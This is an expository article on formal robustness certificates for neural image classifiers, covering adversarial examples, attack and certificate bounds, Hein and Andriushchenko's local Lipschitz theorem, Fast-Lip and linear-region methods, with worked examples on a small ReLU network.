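# Formal robustness guarantees for classifiers: early certification methods and their successors

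## What a robustness certificate promises

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers that make up an image through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce a score for each class, then choose the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's decision is the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The first certificates for neural classifiers date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers already knew that networks with excellent test results could fail on altered images that a person can hardly tell from the originals.

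Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported these failures and named them adversarial examples. They took images that a network classified correctly, searched for a tiny change that would alter the decision, and found one for every sample on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the altered copies look the same as the originals, but the network labels every altered copy as an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training data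 also misclassified some of the altered images, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, and f_j(x) for the score of class j. Let c be the class with the highest score at x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pose the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation over changes δ:

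minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f_l(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some class l other than c, with x + δ a valid input.

For an image, "valid" means that the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Most work on certificates uses either the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one input value. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so a distance means little unless the norm is stated.

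The size of the solution is the true safe radius at x, because no smaller change alters the decision. This radius is hard to compute for neural networks. The problem has many local minima in which a search can get stuck, and it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, common units that output max(0, z) for an input z. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

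Researchers therefore bound the size of the smallest harmful change from above with attacks and from below with certificates. An attack searches for a harmful change. If it finds one of size 0.3, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.3, and it may be much smaller because the search may have missed a better one. If it finds none, one may still exist. A certificate rests on an argument about all changes up to a given size. If it shows that no change up to size 0.1 alters the decision, the radius of the certificate is 0.1 and the smallest harmful change must be larger than that. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also describes proofs as giving lower bounds and attacks as giving upper bounds, and notes that the proofs are much harder to carry out.

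Either bound can be loose. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) computed the true minimum distance for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Where the computation finished, the distance found by a strong attack exceeded the ℓ∞ minimum by about 12% on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) found that the best approximate certificates for some small MNIST networks reached less than half of the true minimum ℓ∞ distance.

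### Defences that failed under later attacks

For several years the usual evidence for a defence was that known attacks failed against it. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which trains one network and then trains a second using the first network's output probabilities as softened labels. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one each for the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and the number of changed pixels. These attacks found adversarial examples that the older ones had missed, and succeeded on 100% of the images tried on distilled networks.

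Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors and evaded them all. Against attacks tailored to the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why so many defences had looked good. It examined nine defences without certificates from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The usual attack computes the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and takes many small steps along it. Seven of the defences spoiled that gradient by using an operation that has no derivative, randomness, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attack then stalls even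 though small changes to the input could still fool the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the operation that lacked a derivative with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Of the two defences that did not spoil the gradient, the stronger was adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered by an attack. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value.

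Athalye and colleagues point out an asymmetry behind this record. An attacker needs only one successful attack to break a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A proof can establish this in a way that more testing cannot. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) credits this "arms race" between attackers and defenders with turning researchers towards certificates.

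### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier classifies correctly. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly under every change within a stated radius. Attacked accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly after a stated attack within that radius, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at that radius, is a lower bound.

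Tjeng and colleagues measured how far attack results and certificates can be from true robustness, using an MNIST network under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. Clean accuracy was 73.9%. A strong gradient attack reduced it to 60.8%, and an earlier proof method had certified 37.5%. Their own search determined whether each test image could be misclassified under such changes, and found that the true robust accuracy was 51.0%. The attack figure was therefore almost ten percentage points too high, while the earlier certified figure was more than thirteen points too low, which is the less dangerous error if anything depends on the classifier.

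### The linear classifier, where the answer is exact

One kind of classifier needs no search at all. A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the input values, so that class j gets the score ⟨w_j, x⟩, where w_j is the list of weights for that class. The margin at x is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose there are only two classes, and let w be the difference between their weights. The margin is then ⟨w, x⟩, and a change δ moves it by ⟨w, δ⟩. In the ℓ2 norm this movement is never larger than ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖, and it is exactly that large when δ points straight against w. A change can therefore bring the margin to zero once its length reaches

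margin / ‖w‖,

and no shorter change can. With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the safe distance is 10/5 = 2, and the change that uses it up is (−1.2, −1.6).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst change moves every input value by the same amount, each in the harmful direction. The safe distance is then 10 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7, giving about 1.43. For a general ℓp norm, the divisor is the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

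With more than two classes, one computes the ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest, which need not belong to the runner-up. A rival that trails by 12 points but whose weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 8 is at a distance of 1.5, nearer than the runner-up in the example above. Hein and Andriushchenko give this formula and note that it is tight for linear classifiers. The smallest successful attack is then exactly as large as the certified distance, at least when limits on the allowed input values don't rule that attack out.

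The formula also suggests why classifiers with many inputs are fragile. With 784 weights of size 1, a change of 0.01 per pixel is invisible but moves the margin by 7.84. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are vulnerable primarily because they behave largely linearly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that a linear classifier withstands random noise better than worst-case changes, by a factor that grows as √d. They trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, on images scaled to length 1. It misclassified 7% of test images. Random noise of length 0.97 seldom changed its decision, while a worst-case change of length 0.08 was enough on average. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average.

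However, Fawzi and his co-authors think the cause is that the classifier is not flexible enough for the task, rather than that it is linear. A more flexible, nonlinear classifier on the same digits did raise the average worst-case distance to 0.32. That figure comes from a search, so it is an upper bound and does not certify anything.

The rate at which a neural network's scores change depends on where the input lies, so no single w describes it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A global constant covers all inputs, and a local one covers only the inputs near a given point. If the gap between the winning score and any rival's has Lipschitz constant L, no change smaller than the margin divided by L can close it. This is the same formula as in the linear case, except that it now gives a lower bound on the change needed instead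 of the exact amount. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that a small Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples, while a large one is inconclusive. The bounds they computed were large. Multiplying the figures they list for the eight main layers of AlexNet, a photograph classifier of that time, gives about 790,000.

### Four choices that fix the meaning of a guarantee

"Certified robustness" can mean different things in different papers, so comparing two papers requires knowing four things about each.

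**A radius or a yes/no answer.** Some methods compute a separate radius for each input. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 theorem gives this radius in terms of the margin and the gradients near the input. Other methods check whether an input is robust within a radius fixed in advance. Reluplex, a verifier from the same year, either proves that no harmful change exists within the given distance or returns one. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find a radius by running it repeatedly, narrowing the range each time, until they knew the radius to within 0.001. Counting the radii that reach a given distance gives the certified accuracy at that distance. A single "no" at 0.3 is less informative, since the same input may be safe at 0.29.

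An exact verifier, such as Reluplex or the method of Tjeng and colleagues, always determines whether a harmful change exists, if it has enough time. A conservative verifier may fail to certify an input that is safe. An early example is the 2017 method of Kolter and Wong, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to search. If the whole larger set stays on the right side of the decision boundary, the input is safe. If part of it crosses, the input may still be safe, because the network may be unable to produce any of the outputs in that part. The certificates a conservative verifier does issue are as valid as those from an exact one. The literature often calls the two kinds complete and incomplete, and a survey, *SoK* (2020), makes this the first division in its taxonomy. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because an exact verifier with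 a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided.

**Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic.** The methods named so far are deterministic, so their certificates are true if the mathematics and arithmetic are correct. Randomized smoothing, which came slightly later, classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The vote covers infinitely many possible copies, so the user estimates the result from a sample, and the certificate holds with a probability chosen beforehand. As of 2020, *SoK* identified no method that was both exact and probabilistic.

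Each of these guarantees covers a single input. A different kind of guarantee bounds a classifier's average loss on every data distribution close to the true one.

### The distributional guarantee

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given input. It considers an adversary who may alter the whole data distribution, as long as the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered distributions is at most ρ. This distance is the least average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving its points. In the paper's experiments, moving an input by a Euclidean distance s has a cost of s², and changing its label is forbidden. Because the limit applies to the average cost, an adversary with ρ = 0.01 can move every input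 by 0.1, or move 1% of inputs by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

The bound comes from putting a price γ on movement. For each data point z₀, compute

φ(z₀) = the maximum over z of [loss(z) − γ · cost(z, z₀)],

which is the most the adversary can get out of that point after paying for the move. An adversary who spends at most ρ on average pays at most γρ on average. The worst average loss can therefore never exceed

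γρ + the average of φ over the data.

This holds for every value of the penalty γ. Because the available data are only a sample from the true distribution, the theorem adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. The complete bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), so a larger t gives more confidence but also a larger error term.

The maximum is difficult to compute because finding it is itself an attack, and an attack that stops short of the true maximum would make the bound false. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring a smooth loss, one whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant, and by setting γ above that constant. The cost term then bends the expression in brackets downwards so strongly that it has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably find. However, a high γ corresponds to a small budget, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate changes. Networks made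 of ReLUs are also not smooth, so the designer has to use other units.

The experiments do not fully match the theorem. On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images, and the plotted certificates omit the sampling error term. The paper acknowledges that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. It also offers a version for a fixed test set, which needs no sampling term but covers only changes to that set.

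A user can derive a bound on the failure rate from a distributional guarantee. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss function, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.07, then at most about 10% of inputs can be misclassified. The guarantee doesn't show which inputs those are, so it cannot replace a certificate for a particular input.

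### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for a single input establishes that the classifier's decision stays the same within a certain radius of that input, but not that the decision is correct. As *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, a classifier that puts every input into the same class is trivially robust. Such a classifier is useless, even though its radius is unlimited at every input. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correctly classified inputs, but it can be computed only where the correct labels are known. On a new input in deployment, the classifier can have a large certified radius and still be wrong.

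A certificate also does not cover changes outside the chosen set. An ℓ∞ certificate at radius 0.1 gives no information about a change of 0.11 to one pixel. It does not cover shifting the whole digit two pixels to the left either, which leaves the digit just as readable but changes many pixel values by nearly the full range.

A less obvious problem arises inside the set when the radius is so large that the right answer changes within it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test images, they looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide changes to the original within the radius. They also altered some images by hand, then asked people to label the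 results. The network's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate still held, because the network kept its original decision, but that decision was wrong for images that had become a different digit.

The effect depends strongly on the radius. Changes made by hand altered the label people gave to 88% of images at a radius of 0.4 and 26% at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so a better norm will not remove it entirely. Whoever sets the radius has to look at inputs altered by that amount and check that the correct label is still the same.

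### A network small enough to check by hand

For real networks the true safe radius is usually unknown, which makes it hard to see how much a method gives away. The following network has one input and two ReLUs, and its true radius is easy to find:

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The function g is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. Inputs with g(x) > 0 are class A, and all others are class B.

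At the input x = 1, g is 0.5, so the decision is A. With g as the score of class A and 0 as the score of class B, the margin is 0.5. Increasing x never changes the decision. Decreasing x leaves g at 0.5 until x = 0.5, after which g falls, reaching 0 at x = 0. The decision changes only there, so the true safe radius at x = 1 is 1. This radius is the same in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, which are equal for a single input value.

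The linear formula fails on this network. The slope of g at x = 1 is zero, so dividing the margin of 0.5 by the slope would give an unlimited radius, even though the input x = 0, at a distance of only 1, belongs to class B. A valid certificate has to account for the slope at every point the altered input could reach, not just at the original input.

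## Computing a safe radius from the margin and the local gradient

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the size of the slope gives the exact safe distance, because the slope is the same everywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko extended this method to classifiers whose slope varies by using the steepest slope anywhere the altered input could lie. Their theorem covers any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable, meaning every score has a gradient at every input and the gradient changes without jumps. The gradient ∇f_j(y) is the list of slopes of class j's score at the input y, one for each component of y.

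### The theorem and its proof

Write h_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) for the lead of the predicted class c over a rival class j. The margin is the smallest of these leads. For any distance R, let

L_j(R) = the maximum of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖_p ≤ R.

This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, that is, the local Lipschitz constant of the lead over class j in the ball of radius R around x. The p-norm measures changes to the input, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, as in the linear case. Theorem 2.1 of the paper states that the decision stays the same for every change δ with

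‖δ‖_p ≤ max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of h_j(x) / L_j(R) }.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the lead at the end of the line is the lead at the start plus all the small changes along the way:

h_j(x + δ) = h_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇h_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

Class j can catch up with class c only if the integral is −h_j(x) or lower. Hölder's inequality limits how low it can go. By this inequality, the absolute value of ⟨a, b⟩ is at most ‖a‖_q times ‖b‖_p, which is also where the divisor in the linear formula comes from. A change that lets class j catch up must therefore satisfy

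‖δ‖_p ≥ h_j(x) / ∫₀¹ ‖∇h_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The denominator is the average steepness of the lead along the line. Nobody can compute it in advance, because the line depends on the unknown δ, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace it with L_j(R), the maximum steepness over the whole ball. This can only make the bound smaller, so the bound remains valid, but only for changes that stay inside the ball. A harmful change must be longer than R or at least h_j(x)/L_j(R) long, so any change shorter than both is safe. The smallest of these radii over all rival classes is safe for all of them. The argument works for any R, so the user can choose the R that gives the largest safe radius.

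### Finding the best R by binary search

As R grows, the ball contains more inputs, so the steepest slope inside it cannot decrease, and the ratio h_j(x)/L_j(R) therefore cannot increase. The certificate is the smaller of R and this ratio. It equals R when R is small and the ratio when R is large, so it is largest where R equals the ratio.

Suppose that the lead is 1 and the steepest slope within R is 2 + 10R. At R = 0.1 the ratio is 0.33, and the certificate is only 0.1. At R = 0.5 the ratio has dropped to 0.14, which is now the certificate. The two are equal at about 0.23. A binary search finds this point by trying a value of R, moving up if the ratio is larger than R and down if it is smaller, and halving the range each time. Every value tried gives a valid certificate, so stopping the search early makes the radius smaller but never wrong. (The paper describes its bound on the slope as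 decreasing in R. This is a slip, since the slope bound increases and the ratio decreases.)

The harder task is finding L_j(R), a maximum over infinitely many inputs. The user needs a provable upper bound on it, because a sample of inputs may miss the steepest slope, and the resulting radius could then be too large. Hein and Andriushchenko derive such bounds for two kinds of classifier, both in the ℓ2 norm.

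### The bound for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer has units r = 1, …, U. Unit r computes a weighted sum ⟨u_r, x⟩ of the input values and applies a function σ to it. The score of class j is a weighted sum of the results:

f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr σ(⟨u_r, x⟩).

The theorem excludes ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The paper therefore uses softplus units, σ(z) = (1/a) log(1 + e^(az)), which approach the ReLU as a grows. Their slope, σ′(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−az)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The experiments use a = 10.

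The squared length of the gradient of the lead is a sum over pairs of units:

‖∇h_j(y)‖² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩), with β_rm = (w_cr − w_jr)(w_cm − w_jm)⟨u_r, u_m⟩.

The numbers β_rm depend only on the weights, so only the slopes σ′ vary with the input. Within the ball, the sum that enters unit r stays between ⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖ and ⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖. Because σ′ is increasing, the unit's slope stays between the values of σ′ at these two ends. Call them s⁻_r and s⁺_r. Proposition 2.2 is then

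L_j(R)² ≤ Σ_r Σ_m [ max(β_rm, 0) s⁺_r s⁺_m + min(β_rm, 0) s⁻_r s⁻_m ].

When β_rm is positive, the two units reinforce each other's effect on the lead. The gradient is then longest when both slopes are as steep as possible, so the bound uses s⁺. When β_rm is negative, the units partly cancel each other. The gradient is then longest when they cancel least, so the bound uses s⁻.

At R = 0 the two slopes of each unit are equal and the formula is exact. For larger R the formula overestimates because it treats every pair separately. The same unit can count as steep in one pair and flat in another, although any actual input gives it a single slope.

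### The bound for Gaussian kernels

A Gaussian kernel classifier scores a class by summing a weight times exp(−γ‖x − x_r‖²) over all training examples x_r, so examples near the input x count most. The squared gradient of the lead is again a sum over pairs, this time of training examples. Each term contains the product ⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ and two exponentials. Hein and Andriushchenko work out the largest and smallest values of the product and the exponentials within the ball, then combine them according to the sign of the weights.

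They call the result "not very tight", because bounding the sum element by element is pessimistic. The product and the exponentials in a single term may reach their extremes at different inputs, and so may different terms. These errors accumulate over the 3.6 billion ordered pairs of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The bound also took so much computation that they certified only the kernel classifiers with the best training settings.

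The kernel classifiers received smaller certificates than the neural networks, which Hein and Andriushchenko attribute mostly to the loose bound. For one MNIST digit shown in the paper, the attack had to change the image more to fool a kernel classifier than to fool any of the networks. A small certificate can thus come from a weak proof rather than a fragile classifier, so comparing classifiers by certificates from different bounds can rank them wrongly.

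### Local and global constants on the example network

A global constant is much simpler to compute. For one hidden layer, let U also stand for the matrix whose rows are the u_r, and ‖U‖ for its operator norm, the most it can stretch any vector. Softplus units and ReLUs never increase the distance between two values, so the lead over class j can change by at most

‖w_c − w_j‖ · ‖U‖

per unit of change in the input. After computing this number once, the user can certify each new input with a single division and no search over R.

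The example network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) shows that the global constant can give a radius much smaller than the true one. At x = 1 the margin is 0.5 and the true safe radius is 1. Both hidden units have input weight 1, so a change of 1 in x changes their inputs by (1, 1), a vector of length √2. The output weights are (1, −1), also of length √2. The global bound is therefore √2 × √2 = 2, and the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The bound is twice the maximum slope of g, which is 1, because it multiplies the worst cases of the two layers even though the output weights cancel any change that affects both units equally.

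To compute the local constant, we treat each ReLU as the limit of increasingly steep softplus functions. If R is below 0.5, every input in the ball lies above 0.5, where both units are active and their slopes approach 1. In Proposition 2.2, the two terms that pair a unit with itself contribute 1 each and the two mixed terms contribute −1 each, so the bound on the gradient is zero. The ratio therefore has no upper limit, and the certificate is R, which can go up to 0.5.

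Increasing R beyond 0.5 does not improve the certificate, because the second unit may then be switched off, the mixed terms disappear, and the bound jumps to √2. The ratio is then about 0.35, and even with the exact maximum slope of 1 in place of √2, it would be only 0.5. The local certificate for this network is therefore 0.5, twice the global one and half the true radius.

The theorem gives half the exact radius because its proof replaces the average slope along the path with the maximum. From x = 1 to x = 0, the slope of g is 0 for the first half of the distance and 1 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Dividing the margin by this average gives the exact radius, 0.5/0.5 = 1, while dividing by the maximum gives 0.5/1 = 0.5.

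### How much the local constant gains on real data

Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed both certificates for the test images. The table shows the average ratio of the global radius to the local radius. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, the paper's own training method, penalises differences between the class gradients at the training images.

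| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularisation | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global certificate gave a smaller radius than the local one in every case. For the unregularised MNIST network, the local method increased the radius by less than 50%, which may not justify a separate search for every image. For the CIFAR-10 network with dropout, it increased the radius nearly eightfold. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation lowered the ratio of global to local radius on MNIST from 0.69 to 0.21. This makes sense because flattening the function around the training images lowers the local constant without necessarily lowering the global one.

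The table compares two upper bounds, both of which may be far above the true constants. Part of the gain may come from Proposition 2.2 accounting for cancellation between units, which the product of norms ignores. On the example network, the proposition's formula gives √2 even for a ball of unlimited size, while the product gives 2.

The paper's argument for local constants does not depend on these particular bounds. An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between classes. The sharp transitions would determine its global constant, which would apply even to inputs far from them. A local constant is small wherever the classifier is flat, so the radius can grow until the ball reaches a transition.

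Hein and Andriushchenko also bound the difference between two scores, whereas earlier work on Lipschitz constants had proposed bounding each score alone. If two scores both rise with slope 10 in the same direction, their difference does not change, but adding their separate slopes gives a bound of 20. Small constants for the individual scores guarantee a small constant for the difference, but the difference can also have a small constant when the individual scores have large ones.

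### Whether this was the first certificate

Hein and Andriushchenko state that they show formal, instance-specific guarantees "for the first time". A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published their paper, agreed as far as the reviewer knew, but limited the claim to guarantees "at an example level". The reviewer also found the experiments not very insightful because they used very simple models on small datasets.

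Most of the global method was already available in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer by the operator norm of its weights, observed that ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) never increase distances, and multiplied the layer constants together. They used a Fourier transform to compute the norm of a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image. They used these numbers to diagnose instability and suggested penalising them in training, but did not divide a margin by them to get a radius for an image. Such a radius would have been valid but nearly useless, because with the product of about 790,000 for AlexNet, a margin of 10 gives a radius of about 0.00001.

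In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) nevertheless credit the 2013 paper with a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. They add that the bound is usually too loose to be useful, and they call the work of Hein and Andriushchenko pioneering.

*Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Peck, Roels and colleagues, 2017), from the same conference, also derives lower bounds for individual inputs. It passes a bound back through the network one layer at a time and, unlike Proposition 2.2, covers convolutional and max-pooling layers. Peck and colleagues report that the time needed for one input grows at most linearly with the number of parameters, and that they found no violations of the bounds on MNIST or CIFAR-10. However, a NIPS reviewer noted that the changes found by a simple gradient attack were several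 orders of magnitude larger than the bounds. The reviewer suggested that the bounds might be loose or the attack weak, and asked for stronger attacks to help distinguish these explanations. Hein and Andriushchenko describe their own certificates as "not too far away" from the changes their attack found.

Exact verifiers could also certify individual inputs by 2017. Weng and colleagues list several from that year, including Reluplex and methods that encode each ReLU's on-or-off state as a binary variable. These verifiers produce stronger results than a lower bound, but they worked only on very small networks. Weng and colleagues say Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input of a network with 300 hidden units.

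It is disputed whether an earlier paper, *Measuring neural net robustness with constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016), provides a guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) listed it among countermeasures that give none, but *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) cites it as work on provable guarantees.

The claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The general formula for computing a radius for each input from the margin and the local gradient was new, and so was the bound that made this radius computable for a network with 1,024 hidden units. Earlier work had already proved robustness for single inputs and used Lipschitz constants to bound it.

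### Why the bound stopped at one hidden layer

Hein and Andriushchenko say that their technique works in principle for any number of layers, but the amount of computation rises rapidly because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. With one hidden layer, each path from input to output passes through a single unit, and the squared gradient has one term for each pair of units. For 1,024 units, that is about a million terms. With two such layers, each path passes through one unit in each layer, so there are about a million paths and a trillion pairs of paths. They also include a 32-layer residual network, but report only the results of attacks on it. They describe finding tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

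The requirement of a continuous gradient was easier to remove. Weng and another group of co-authors had already extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming only that the scores are Lipschitz continuous. They used the extended theorem for CLEVER, a score that is not a certificate because it estimates the local Lipschitz constant from samples.

### Fast-Lip: bounding the gradient layer by layer

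Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lip algorithm replaces the estimate with a proven bound. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1. For a given radius ε, the algorithm first computes a lower and an upper limit for the sum entering each unit. If both limits are positive, the unit is active for every input in the ball and its slope is 1. If both are negative, its slope is 0, and otherwise the slope could be either.

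With one hidden layer, the slope of the lead with respect to input value k is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is the unit's output weight times its ReLU slope times its weight for input k. Units that are always active contribute a fixed amount. For units that may be active or inactive, Fast-Lip adds only the positive terms to get an upper limit and only the negative terms to get a lower limit. In a deeper network, the limits for one layer become the starting values for the next, and the sign of each weight determines whether the upper or the lower limit applies.

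The algorithm then takes the limit with the larger absolute value for each input value and computes the q-norm of the resulting list. This norm is at least as large as the true local constant L. The certificate is again the smaller of ε and the lead divided by L, with the norm used in place of L.

On the example network at x = 1, both units are active for any ε below 0.5. Their contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, so the slope is zero and the certificate is ε. For ε between 0.5 and 1, the second unit may be active or inactive, so the slope lies between 0 and 1 and the ratio of the margin to the maximum slope is 0.5. Fast-Lip therefore certifies a radius of 0.5, the same as the 2017 method.

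Fast-Lip avoids the explosion in the number of paths by storing only two limits for each matrix entry. The work per layer is similar to that of the matrix products in an ordinary pass through the network. However, the limits do not record which combinations of units can occur, and this loss of information accumulates with depth. Weng and colleagues compared the results with the product of operator norms and with a strong attack. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for 100 test images, and the number of layers includes the output layer.

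| Network | Fast-Lip | Product of norms | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.590 | 0.402 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.270 | 0.102 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.065 | 0.177 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0142 | 0.0033 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0108 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0041 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |

These distances apply only to changing the prediction to one randomly chosen rival class per image. A certified radius against all rival classes would be equal or smaller.

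Fast-Lip certified almost a third of the distance at which the attack succeeded with two layers, but less than half a percent with six. At four and six layers it did worse than the global product, even though the true local constant can never exceed the global one, because the slack accumulated in the limits outweighed the benefit of looking only at nearby inputs. Both methods give valid certificates, so a user can compute both and keep the larger.

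In the ℓ∞ norm, Fast-Lip certified larger radii than the product of norms at every depth, and the difference was usually large. On the two-layer MNIST network, it certified a radius of 0.025, compared with 0.0026 for the product of norms. But its companion algorithm, Fast-Lin, which bounds the scores directly instead of their gradients, gave larger radii than Fast-Lip in both norms on every network tested. Fast-Lip gave larger radii than Fast-Lin only in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and only on two-layer networks.

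On networks with 20 units per layer, which were small enough to compute the exact distance, Fast-Lip certified 35% of the true ℓ∞ distance for two layers and 21% for three. Weng and colleagues prove a limit on all fast methods. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true ℓ1 distance for every ReLU network with n units. For 10,000 units this factor is about 9. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be much easier to certify.

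### Linear regions: a ball in which the gradient is constant

Croce and colleagues avoided having to bound a varying gradient. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions within which each unit stays either on or off, so the scores are linear functions of the input and the gradient is constant. A single pass through the network at x finds these linear functions, however many layers there are. The method then compares the distance from x to the edge of its region with the distance from x to the decision boundary that these functions define.

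The distance from x to the edge of the region, d_B, is the smallest distance at which any hidden unit would switch. Inside the region, the sum entering each unit is a linear function of the input, so the unit's switching distance is the absolute value of that sum at x divided by the q-norm of its gradient.

The linear formula for classifiers gives the distance to the decision boundary, d_D. This distance is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the predicted class's lead in score divided by the q-norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients.

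If d_D is no larger than d_B, the nearest point on the linear decision boundary lies inside the region, where the linear description is correct, so the smallest harmful change has size exactly d_D. If d_B is smaller, the linear description stops being valid at distance d_B, before the decision boundary, so d_B is only a lower bound on that size. In both cases the certificate is the smaller of the two distances. Theorem 2.1 gives the same value with R = d_B, because the gradient is constant within that ball.

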